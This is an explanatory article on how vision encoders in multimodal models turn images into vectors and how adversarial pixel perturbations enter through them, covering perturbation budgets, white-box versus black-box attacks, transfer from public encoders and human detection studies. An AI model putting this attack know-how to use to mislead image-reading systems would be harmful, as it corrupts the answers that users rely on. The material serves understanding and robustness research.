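# Vision encoders in multimodal models and how adversarial perturbations enter through them

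## What are vision encoders and adversarial perturbations?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the image contains. In most chatbots that accept photographs, a language model uses these vectors to answer questions about the image. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. In an image, it is a pattern added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that can lead the model to describe an object that is not there.

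Researchers described such perturbations in image classifiers in 2013, about a decade before chatbots took images as input. Work on attacking multimodal models (language models that take images, audio or video as well as text) still concentrates on the visual side. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) characterised 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve image or video input and nine involve audio. The survey included only peer-reviewed publications in English, so its counts measure academic attention, not how often people attack systems in use.

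### From pixels to text

A digital image is an array of numbers. An ordinary colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. With 8 bits each, these are whole numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Programs usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, which is why papers give changes to pixels as fractions such as 4/255.

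Raw pixel values are a poor guide to content. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, a great many of the numbers change while the picture still shows the same dog. An embedding is supposed to be steadier. It is a vector by which a network represents an input or part of one, and training arranges these vectors so that inputs with similar content end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

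$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI published in 2021, is trained so that the embeddings of an image and its caption have a high cosine.

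Language models work on vectors too. The model's software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The model uses the whole sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the calculation. This calculation doesn't require the vectors to come from words.

A typical vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) has three parts. The vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and produces vectors for them. A small network called the connector converts those vectors to the size the language model takes. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the vectors of the user's question and generates the answer. The connector can be very simple. The first version of LLaVA, an open model from 2023, used a single trainable matrix to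 join a pretrained CLIP encoder and language model. In this design, the language model never receives the pixels, so the image can affect its answer only through the encoder's output.

### How researchers found adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a very small change to a correctly classified picture can change its label, contrary to what people who built image classifiers had long assumed. They took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier assign $l$ to $x+r$ while keeping every pixel in its allowed range. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they selected pictures at random and changed each one until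 the network labelled it an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. The same researchers added noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable (a standard deviation of 1), and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Since these changes were much smaller than the noise, the damage came from their direction.

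Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs adversarial examples. Their search for them was slow, and a year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single calculation, which the researchers justified by the near-linear way networks add up their inputs. In a demonstration that has become the field's standard illustration, they added an unnoticeable pattern to a picture of a panda, and a network classified the result as a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

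### The budget, and what a viewer notices

An attacker who could change an image without limit could simply replace the panda with a gibbon, so experiments need a rule about size. The most common one caps the change to each pixel value. With $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the perturbed one,

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{that is,}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

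The index $i$ runs over every pixel in each of the three colour planes, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The rule limits how much each value can change but not how many values change, so all 150,528 values may move by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. Other rules limit how many pixels change or the overall distance between the two images, which Szegedy and colleagues tried to minimise. Some papers write $\varepsilon = 8$ where others write 8/255.

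Goodfellow and colleagues based their bound on the precision of 8-bit images. Such an image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when they differ by less than that. The budgets in current use, mostly between 2/255 and 16/255, are too large for this argument. They rest on the looser claim that a viewer will not notice the change or will not care.

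A perturbation with a budget of 2/255 can move a mid-grey pixel value of 128 to anywhere from 126 to 130. The range is 124 to 132 at 4/255, 120 to 136 at 8/255, and 112 to 144 at 16/255, where the change can reach about 6% of full brightness in either direction. Experiments do not agree very well on how these changes look.

Viewers can spot a perturbation most easily when they see the original and perturbed images side by side. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated 31 such pairs on a scale where 1 meant similar or imperceptibly different, 2 meant perceptibly but not annoyingly different, and 3 meant annoyingly different. Average ratings stayed below 2 for perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32.

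Judging single images is closer to ordinary life, and two studies of it found different detection rates. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to mark each of 50 bird photographs as perturbed or not. Viewers did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but they caught more than half of the perturbed images from 4/255 upwards and more than 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew they were looking for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of perturbed images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

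Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants a sample at 8/255 beforehand, and the 50 photographs were ten birds in five versions each, including the clean one, so participants could compare them. The kind of perturbation also matters. In a second test in the 2026 paper, ten people looked at 40 images from four attack methods, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the methods and do not measure detection, but the differences are large enough to show that some methods produce much more visible perturbations than others at the same budget.

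A perturbation of 2/255 is generally close to invisible, and one of 4/255 is borderline for someone looking for it. At 8/255, whether a forewarned viewer notices the change depends on the pattern. At 16/255, the change is obvious next to the original image but can still go unnoticed without it. Visible perturbations tend to look like noise or an imaging fault, and viewers still recognize the panda.

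Even so, adversarial perturbations can influence people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two perturbed versions of one picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. At budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, participants chose the version perturbed towards the named class more often than chance, but only by a few percentage points. The effect grew with the budget, but was small compared with the effect of the same images on a network.

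### What the attacker knows and wants

An experiment must also specify how much the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. In a black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can at most send inputs and see the answers, like a customer of a commercial service. In a grey-box setting, the attacker knows part of the model. For vision-language models, that part is often the encoder, because developers build public encoders into systems whose other components they keep private.

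Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterised, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mix several levels. Knowledge of encoders contributes more than the small grey-box count suggests, because many black-box attacks begin with a public encoder as a stand-in for the hidden one. The survey lists one 2023 work under both black-box and grey-box. White-box results show how badly a model can fail in the worst case, while black-box results are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product.

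Aims differ too. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, and a targeted attack needs one particular answer. If $F$ is the model, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ a loss that grows as the output moves away from a given text or label $y$, then the two searches are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{true}}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

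An untargeted attack on a photograph of an elephant succeeds if the model stops reporting an elephant. A targeted attack has to make the model report a particular wrong object, such as a clock, which is usually harder because only one of the many possible mistakes counts. Researchers with white-box access mostly run either attack using projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps and keeps the total change within the perturbation budget.

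A perturbation transfers when it was computed on one model and also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues also provided the first evidence of transfer, by computing perturbations for each of six digit classifiers and testing them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so transfer was possible but very uneven. An attacker who can't inspect or query a model has to rely on transfer.

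Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has perturbed within a stated budget. It depends so heavily on the budget that a figure quoted without one is nearly meaningless. In Redgrave and Czajka's example, an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier trained on small pictures from ten classes labelled 91.7% of clean test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, its accuracy fell to 39.2% at a budget of 1/255, 6.5% at 2/255, and practically zero at 4/255.

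Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the perturbation budget. It is the share of answers that stay correct under the attacks tried, so adding a better attack can only lower it. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) give this warning about *RAID*, their benchmark of ready-made perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. Failing the benchmark shows that a detector is not robust, but a detector that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

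### Scoring captions and answers

A vision-language model produces sentences, so measuring damage to its output takes different scores from the right-or-wrong check used for a classifier's label. The common score for captions is CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with several that people wrote for the same image. *CIDEr* (2014) breaks each caption into n-grams (single words and short runs of words) and weights each one. The weight rises with how often the n-gram occurs in the descriptions of this image and falls with how common it is across all images, so "surfboard" gets a high weight while "a" and "on a" get almost none. Each caption becomes a vector of these weights, and the score is the average cosine between the generated caption's vector and those of the human captions, combined over the n-gram lengths.

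Most evaluations use a variant, CIDEr-D. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted it for a public evaluation server because sentences that people judged to be poor could score highly under the original formula. The variant limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions whose length differs from that of the human captions. The usual implementation scales the similarity up, so CIDEr is not a percentage, and good captioning models score above 100. The score drops sharply when an attack changes the main nouns, so it is a reasonable measure of untargeted damage. It does not measure whether the new caption is the one the attacker wanted, so targeted attacks need a separate success rate.

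The other task is visual question answering, in which the model gets an image and a question such as "What colour is the bus?". Simple accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference, is too strict for free text: *Visual question answering* (2025) gives the example of "dog" failing against a reference of "dogs". The original benchmark, *VQA* (2015), softened this by collecting ten human answers per question and scoring a model's answer by agreement:

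$$\text{accuracy}=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

An answer earns full marks if three or more people gave it, and two thirds if two people did. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles.

Under this lenient rule, both answers to a yes/no question can earn full marks if each gets at least three annotators' votes. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field's datasets and methods, reports that answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions, when the score should be near 50%. A model could get that score without using the image, so a sensible baseline for an attacked model's accuracy on yes/no questions is well above zero.

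## How does a vision transformer turn pixels into vectors?

Most vision encoders in current use are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They changed the transformer, the kind of network used in language models, as little as possible so that it would accept square image patches in place of words. Earlier image classifiers mostly relied on convolution, which slides small filters across the image.

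Muse Glimmer is a convenient example because its developers give the encoder's full dimensions. Meta released the open model, which has about 30 billion parameters, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face (2026) in August 2026. The encoder has about 1.8 billion of those parameters and belongs to a family that Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Perception Encoder*. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the team's October 2026 report, describes how the model uses the encoder.

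### Preparing the image

A photograph usually arrives as a compressed file, such as a JPEG. Software decodes the file into an array of red, green and blue values, then resizes the array to dimensions the encoder accepts. Each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones, so fine detail disappears when the image shrinks. At 448 × 448 pixels, Muse Glimmer's reference size, the resized array contains 448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 numbers.

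The software then normalises these numbers. For each colour channel $c$ it subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Both constants are often set to 0.5, which maps values between 0 and 1 to values between −1 and 1. Networks train more steadily on inputs centred near zero. The same constants apply to every image.

### From patches to vectors

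Muse Glimmer's encoder uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a 448 × 448 image gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The encoder puts these numbers in one list and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights to produce a vector of 1,536 numbers. This length, called the encoder's width, stays the same through every later layer.

For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ with $C$ colour channels, a patch side of $P$ and an encoder width of $D$, the number of patches $N$ and the encoder's starting sequence $z_0$ are

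$$N=\frac{HW}{P^2},\qquad z_0=[\,x^1E;\;x^2E;\;\dots;\;x^NE\,]+E_{\text{pos}},\qquad E\in\mathbb{R}^{(P^2C)\times D}.$$

Here $x^i$ is the list of pixel values in patch $i$, $E$ is the learned matrix, and $E_{\text{pos}}$ contains the position information. In Muse Glimmer, $E$ has 588 × 1,536 = 903,168 weights, and the model uses the same weights for every patch.

Each of the 1,536 entries is a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values. Each column of $E$ can be pictured as a small pattern, with the corresponding entry measuring how strongly the patch matches it. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined the weights of a trained model, the main patterns looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch. The step is linear, so shrinking a change to the pixels shrinks the resulting change in the vector by the same factor.

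The map doesn't have to lose any information either, since 1,536 numbers are more than enough to store 588. This depends on the dimensions, though, and one of the 2020 models compressed the 3,072 numbers in each 32 × 32 pixel patch into 1,024. Model names usually include the patch size. ViT-L/32 is a "Large" vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, and Muse Glimmer's encoder is a ViT-G/14.

Vision transformers use patches instead of individual pixels to reduce computation. A transformer compares the elements of its input in pairs, and the 200,704 pixels in a 448 × 448 image would make about 40 billion pairs. Dividing the image into 1,024 patches reduces this to about one million.

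### Where each patch belongs

The comparisons do not depend on the order of the patches. If someone shuffled the patches of a face, an encoder without position information would produce the same vectors in shuffled order. The encoder therefore has a learned vector for each place in the grid, stored as a row of $E_{\text{pos}}$, and adds it to the vector of the patch in that place.

In the 2020 design, the position vectors start with no information about rows and columns, and the model learns the geometry from its training images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches ended up with similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. Using position vectors that explicitly encoded both dimensions did not significantly improve performance.

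A table of learned position vectors has a fixed number of entries, so it has too few for an image larger than those used in training. The standard remedy is interpolation, which stretches the trained table over the larger grid of patches and fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring entries.

### The attention layers

At this stage the vector for a patch of brown fur contains nothing about the rest of the picture. Attention is the operation that mixes information between patches. For every patch, a layer computes three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the patch's current vector by learned matrices. The dot product of one patch's query and another patch's key is a score, and the score determines how much of the second patch's value goes into the first patch's result. With $z$ as the table of patch vectors, one row per patch,

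$$[q,k,v]=zU_{qkv},\qquad A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \operatorname{SA}(z)=Av.$$

$U_{qkv}$ holds the learned matrices and $D_h$ is the length of a query. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$ stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each patch's output is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by that patch's row of weights. The patch of fur might have its largest weights on patches that show an ear and a muzzle, so its vector would reflect a dog and not just a brown texture.

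A layer runs several such calculations, or heads, side by side. The encoder in Muse Glimmer has 16, and the usual even split of its width gives each head vectors of 1,536 / 16 = 96 numbers. The layer joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one more matrix. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes each patch vector separately. In full, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z'_\ell=\operatorname{MSA}(\operatorname{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\operatorname{MLP}(\operatorname{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell.$$

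MSA is attention with several heads, and LN rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The attention and MLP steps each add their output to a patch's existing vector, so the vector changes incrementally through the 50 layers.

Nearly all of the encoder's weights are in these layers. The MLP widens each vector from 1,536 to 8,960 numbers, then shrinks it back. The MLP and attention matrices together have about 37 million weights per layer, or 1.85 billion over 50 layers. The map from pixels to vectors has fewer than one million.

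In the original design, every layer compares every patch with every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance in the image between the patches that each attention head combined. In the first layers, some heads already combined patches from across most of the image while others combined only nearby ones, and the typical distance grew with depth. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, lists "sparse block attention" among the features of Muse Glimmer's encoder, so not every layer of that encoder compares all pairs of patches.

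The same documentation lists a newer way of handling position, rotary position embedding (RoPE). Each layer rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to the patch's position before it takes their dot products. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k),$$

so the score depends on how far apart two patches are and not on where the pair lies. The two-dimensional version uses some entries of the vector for the horizontal offset and others for the vertical one. Bolya and colleagues added it to every layer and kept the older table of positions as well. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, rose by 0.3 percentage points, and the average over six test sets, including sketches and objects in odd settings, rose by 0.9. They call that average "robustness", but it doesn't measure resistance to adversarial perturbations.

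### What comes out

For a 448 × 448 image, the last layer of Muse Glimmer's encoder produces 1,024 patch tokens of 1,536 numbers each. Each patch token still corresponds to one place in the image, but after 50 layers its content can depend on any other part.

Many encoders also produce a class token. In the 2020 design, this is an extra learned vector at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch but takes part in attention like the other tokens, and its final value summarizes the whole image, so a classifier can use it to predict the label. The smaller encoders in the Perception Encoder family have a class token, but the large version, which has the same dimensions as Muse Glimmer's encoder, does not. When training the large version requires a single vector per image, an additional attention block computes a weighted summary of the patch tokens.

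Bolya and colleagues found that the most useful vectors for answering questions or estimating depth came from intermediate layers of their encoder rather than the last, and that the best layer varied by task. They then trained variants of the encoder to produce those features at the last layer.

### Learning from captions

All the matrices above start as random numbers, and the design contains very few assumptions about images. A convolutional network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object is the same wherever it appears, but a vision transformer has to learn both from data. In the 2020 experiments, transformers trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, and they matched or beat them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million pictures. Today's encoders need far more pictures than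 people have labelled by hand, so developers turned to captions from the web.

CLIP established this approach. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, which worked, but the network learned slowly. Training it to match each image with its caption was four times as efficient as training it to predict the caption's words in any order, which was already a simpler task than predicting the exact caption.

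CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each produce a single embedding, which the program scales to length 1 so that the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine. Training proceeds in batches. With $N$ pairs in a batch, there are $N^2$ ways to combine an image with a caption, of which $N$ are correct. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ for that of caption $j$, and a learned scale $t$, the loss is

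$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right).$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption $i$. The loss is small when both are close to 1. It is called a contrastive loss because it compares right pairs with wrong ones.

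Take a batch of three pairs, and suppose that the encoders, partway through training, produce these cosines:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a red bus" | "a station clock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Photo of the clock | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With $t=10$, the exponents for the dog photo are 8, 2 and 1, so the right caption gets a probability of 0.997. The exponents for the bus photo are 1, 6 and 5, and its caption gets only 0.73 because the photo's cosine with the clock caption is nearly as high. The clock photo's caption gets 0.98. Down the columns, the probabilities of the right photo for each caption are 0.997, 0.94 and 0.88. Averaging the six negative logarithms gives a loss of about 0.09, compared with 1.10 for guessing at random among three. The bus photo accounts for more than half of this loss, so the next weight update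 will mainly turn its embedding away from the clock caption and towards its own caption.

Matching images to captions is easy with three pairs, but CLIP trained on batches of 32,768. The right caption for a picture of a bus competed with 32,767 others, some probably about other buses. To tell these apart, the encoder has to capture colours, settings, activities and sometimes written words. After training, CLIP could classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network was trained on.

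The encoder may ignore details that rarely help to match an image to its caption, such as the number of windows on the bus, because encoding them does little to reduce the loss. The loss also has no term that compares an image with a slightly altered copy, so it does not directly require the two to have similar embeddings.

### The pairwise version

CLIP's softmax ties all the pairs in a batch together, because every probability has a sum over the whole batch in its denominator. When a batch is spread over many chips, they must exchange all their embeddings to compute those sums. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of image and caption. Their method is called SigLIP, and its loss is

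$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset. The fraction is the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1.

The offset $b$ is necessary because almost all combinations of an image and a text are mismatches. A batch of 32,768 pairs contains more than a billion combinations, and only 32,768 of them match. Zhai and colleagues start with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, so the model initially rates nearly every combination as a mismatch and doesn't spend its first steps learning that matches are rare.

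Suppose training has moved $b$ to −5 by the time the three photos are used. The dog photo and its caption score 10 × 0.8 − 5 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 that they match. The bus photo and its caption get a probability of 0.73. The bus photo and the clock caption score zero, or a probability of 0.5, and this one error accounts for nearly half of the total loss. CLIP's loss requires only that the right caption score higher than the others in the batch, whereas SigLIP's requires every matching pair to score above zero and every other pair below it, whatever else is in the batch.

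In practice the two losses produce similar encoders. The sigmoid loss did clearly better with batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew. Zhai and colleagues tested batches of up to a million pairs and found little benefit beyond 32,000. The sigmoid loss's main advantage was that it used less memory, so four chips could hold a batch of 4,096 pairs, twice as many as with CLIP's loss. *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting these encoders to new subject areas, notes that both losses leave image and caption embeddings in separate regions of the space.

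*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SigLIP, added more languages to the training data and used a recipe that improves patch-level features. Muse Glimmer's encoder family returned to a CLIP-style contrastive loss on a much larger scale, with 5.4 billion image-text pairs and batches of about 131,000.

### Training without captions

An encoder can also learn from images alone. In the DINO family, which Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, two copies of the network process different crops of the same picture. One copy, the student, is trained to reproduce the output of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Their outputs can match only on what the crops have in common, so training pushes the features towards objects and surfaces and away from framing and lighting.

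Siméoni and colleagues (2025) trained the current version, *DINOv3*, without manual annotation. The training set was 1.689 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of encoders on ultrasound images. Long training of large models had tended to degrade the patch tokens, even when the summary of the whole image remained good. To prevent this, DINOv3 computes the cosines between all pairs of patch tokens in an image and keeps these values close to those from an earlier stage of training. *GramLoop* (2026) explains that individual vectors may then change as long as the relations among them hold.

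The resulting patch tokens work well for tasks that depend on location, such as outlining an object or estimating depth. They have no built-in connection to words, so in DINOv3 that connection was added afterwards in a separate step. CLIP and SigLIP have it from the start, which helps explain their popularity in vision-language models. Bolya and colleagues report that intermediate layers of their caption-trained encoder rival an earlier DINO model on spatial tasks, although learning from captions was long thought to make encoders less precise about where things are. The choice of training method may therefore matter less than it seemed.

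### Fixed, tiled and native resolution

CLIP and its early successors each accepted only square images of a single size, often 224 or 336 pixels wide. In *Patch n' Pack*, Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) attribute this to hardware that works most efficiently on batches of identical shape, and to the limits of convolutional networks. The square format suits photographs badly, since most images in the three datasets they examined deviate from a square by more than 20%. The problem is worse for documents because shrinking them makes small print unreadable.

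Two alternatives have largely displaced it. Tiling cuts a large image into squares of the size that the encoder accepts and encodes each one separately, usually along with a thumbnail of the whole. Native resolution keeps the image's proportions and lets the number of patches vary. For a scanned page of 896 × 1,344 pixels and an encoder with 14-pixel patches and 448-pixel squares, the arithmetic is as follows, assuming that attention covers all pairs of patches within a square or image:

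| Method | Input to the encoder | Patches | Pairs per attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | One distorted 448 × 448 square | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Tiled | Six squares and a thumbnail | 7,168 | 7.3 million |
| Native | The whole page | 6,144 | 37.7 million |

The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, names InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V as models that use tiling. It says tiling can break up the global structure of an image and causes redundant computation. The first objection seems right, because a word that straddles two tiles reaches the encoder in two parts. On the second, tiling does produce more patches, but native resolution needs about five times as many attention pairs in this example. Dehghani and colleagues point out that attention makes up a smaller share of total computation as encoders get wider,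 so the overall difference is less than fivefold.

The NaViT encoder made native resolution practical. It packs the patches of several images into one sequence and blocks attention between patches of different images. It also learns separate position vectors for rows and columns and adds them, so it can handle row and column combinations that were absent from its training data. In its developers' comparison, NaViT matched the best conventional vision transformer with a quarter of the computation, chiefly because packing and smaller images let it process more training examples in the same time.

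The 2026 reports mostly take this approach. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* lists Qwen3.5, K2.5 and MiMo as native-resolution models alongside its own. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), on a trillion-parameter scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an encoder whose number of visual tokens depends on the original image size. Native-resolution models can still resize images. Muse Glimmer resizes each image once, keeping its proportions, to fit a whole number of grid cells, and caps the total at the equivalent of 16,384 patches, or a square of 1,792 × 1,792 pixels.

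### Encoders in current open models

The encoders in Keye, Intern-S1-Pro and Muse Glimmer all rely on training that matches images with captions. Keye's encoder started from a published SigLIP model with 400 million parameters and a fixed input of 384 × 384 pixels. Its developers stretched the position table, added rotary embeddings, and continued training with SigLIP's loss on data closer to what the finished model would process. Intern-S1-Pro's encoder was trained contrastively on about 300 million image-text pairs, some of them from Chinese caption collections. Muse Glimmer adopted the Perception Encoder.

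Muse Glimmer's developers froze the encoder once it was joined to the language model, so its weights stayed fixed throughout the model's training. Kuaishou's team froze theirs only for an initial stage, in which they trained just the connector. They then trained all parameters together, beginning with a stage of about one trillion tokens. Freezing saves computation and preserves what the encoder has already learned, while further training can teach it details that captions seldom mention, such as the layout of a receipt.

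Freezing is also common in research. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired each of 70 encoders with three small language models and kept the encoder frozen in all 210 pairings, so that differences in the scores would reflect the encoders. A grey-box attacker with a copy of the public encoder has the exact weights that process the images if the encoder was kept frozen, but only an approximation of them if it was trained further.

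## What does the language model read in those vectors?

Muse Glimmer's encoder produces vectors of 1,536 numbers, while its language model works with vectors of 6,656, so the connector has to convert the first size to the second. When developers join an encoder and a language model that they trained separately, the entries in one network's vectors don't correspond to entries in the other's, so the connector also has to learn a mapping that the language model can use.

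### From patch tokens to visual tokens

The first LLaVA multiplied each patch token by a single matrix, and LLaVA 1.5 replaced that matrix with a small two-layer network. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, write this design as

$$p_i=W_{\text{out}}\,\operatorname{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,v_i),$$

where $v_i$ is a patch token, $p_i$ is the resulting visual token, and the two matrices are learned. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to zero.

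LLaVA's developers train the connector in two stages, which Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, describe. In the first, they freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector on images with captions. If $y_t$ is the caption's $t$-th token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{image}).$$

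Training changes the connector's weights to make the caption more probable. No term in the loss requires a visual token to resemble any word's vector. In the second stage, the developers train the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images.

A connector that treats each patch separately produces one visual token per patch. LLaVA 1.5 produces 576 from an image of 336 × 336 pixels (Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2026, *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens*). Many of these tokens are nearly redundant, so other connectors produce fewer. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, encodes images at 896 × 896 pixels and pools each 4 × 4 block of patches into one token, which leaves 256.

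BLIP-2, a model from 2023, reduces the number with a module called the Q-Former. It uses attention, but its queries are learned vectors that stay the same for every image. In simplified form, query $q_j$ produces

$$r_j=\sum_i a_{ji}\,W_V v_i,\qquad a_{ji}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j\cdot W_K v_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The number of queries determines the number of outputs, so a module with 64 queries would reduce 1,024 patch tokens to 64 vectors. Each can draw on the whole image, so it no longer belongs to one place in the picture. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, point out that nearly all these designs fix the number of visual tokens in advance, whether the picture shows a blank wall or a crowded street.

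### Cross-attention in Flamingo

Flamingo, which DeepMind presented in 2022, also condenses the image with learned queries, but it keeps the resulting vectors out of the language model's input sequence. Extra attention blocks between the language model's layers let the text vectors draw on the image. With $h$ for the text vectors at some layer and $Z$ for the visual vectors, such a block computes

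$$h'=h+\tanh(\alpha)\,\operatorname{CA}(h,Z,Z),\qquad h''=h'+\tanh(\beta)\,\operatorname{FFN}(h').$$

CA is cross-attention, in which the text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values. FFN is a small feed-forward network. The learned numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as gates. Both start at zero, and since $\tanh(0)=0$, the language model initially behaves exactly as it would without the image.

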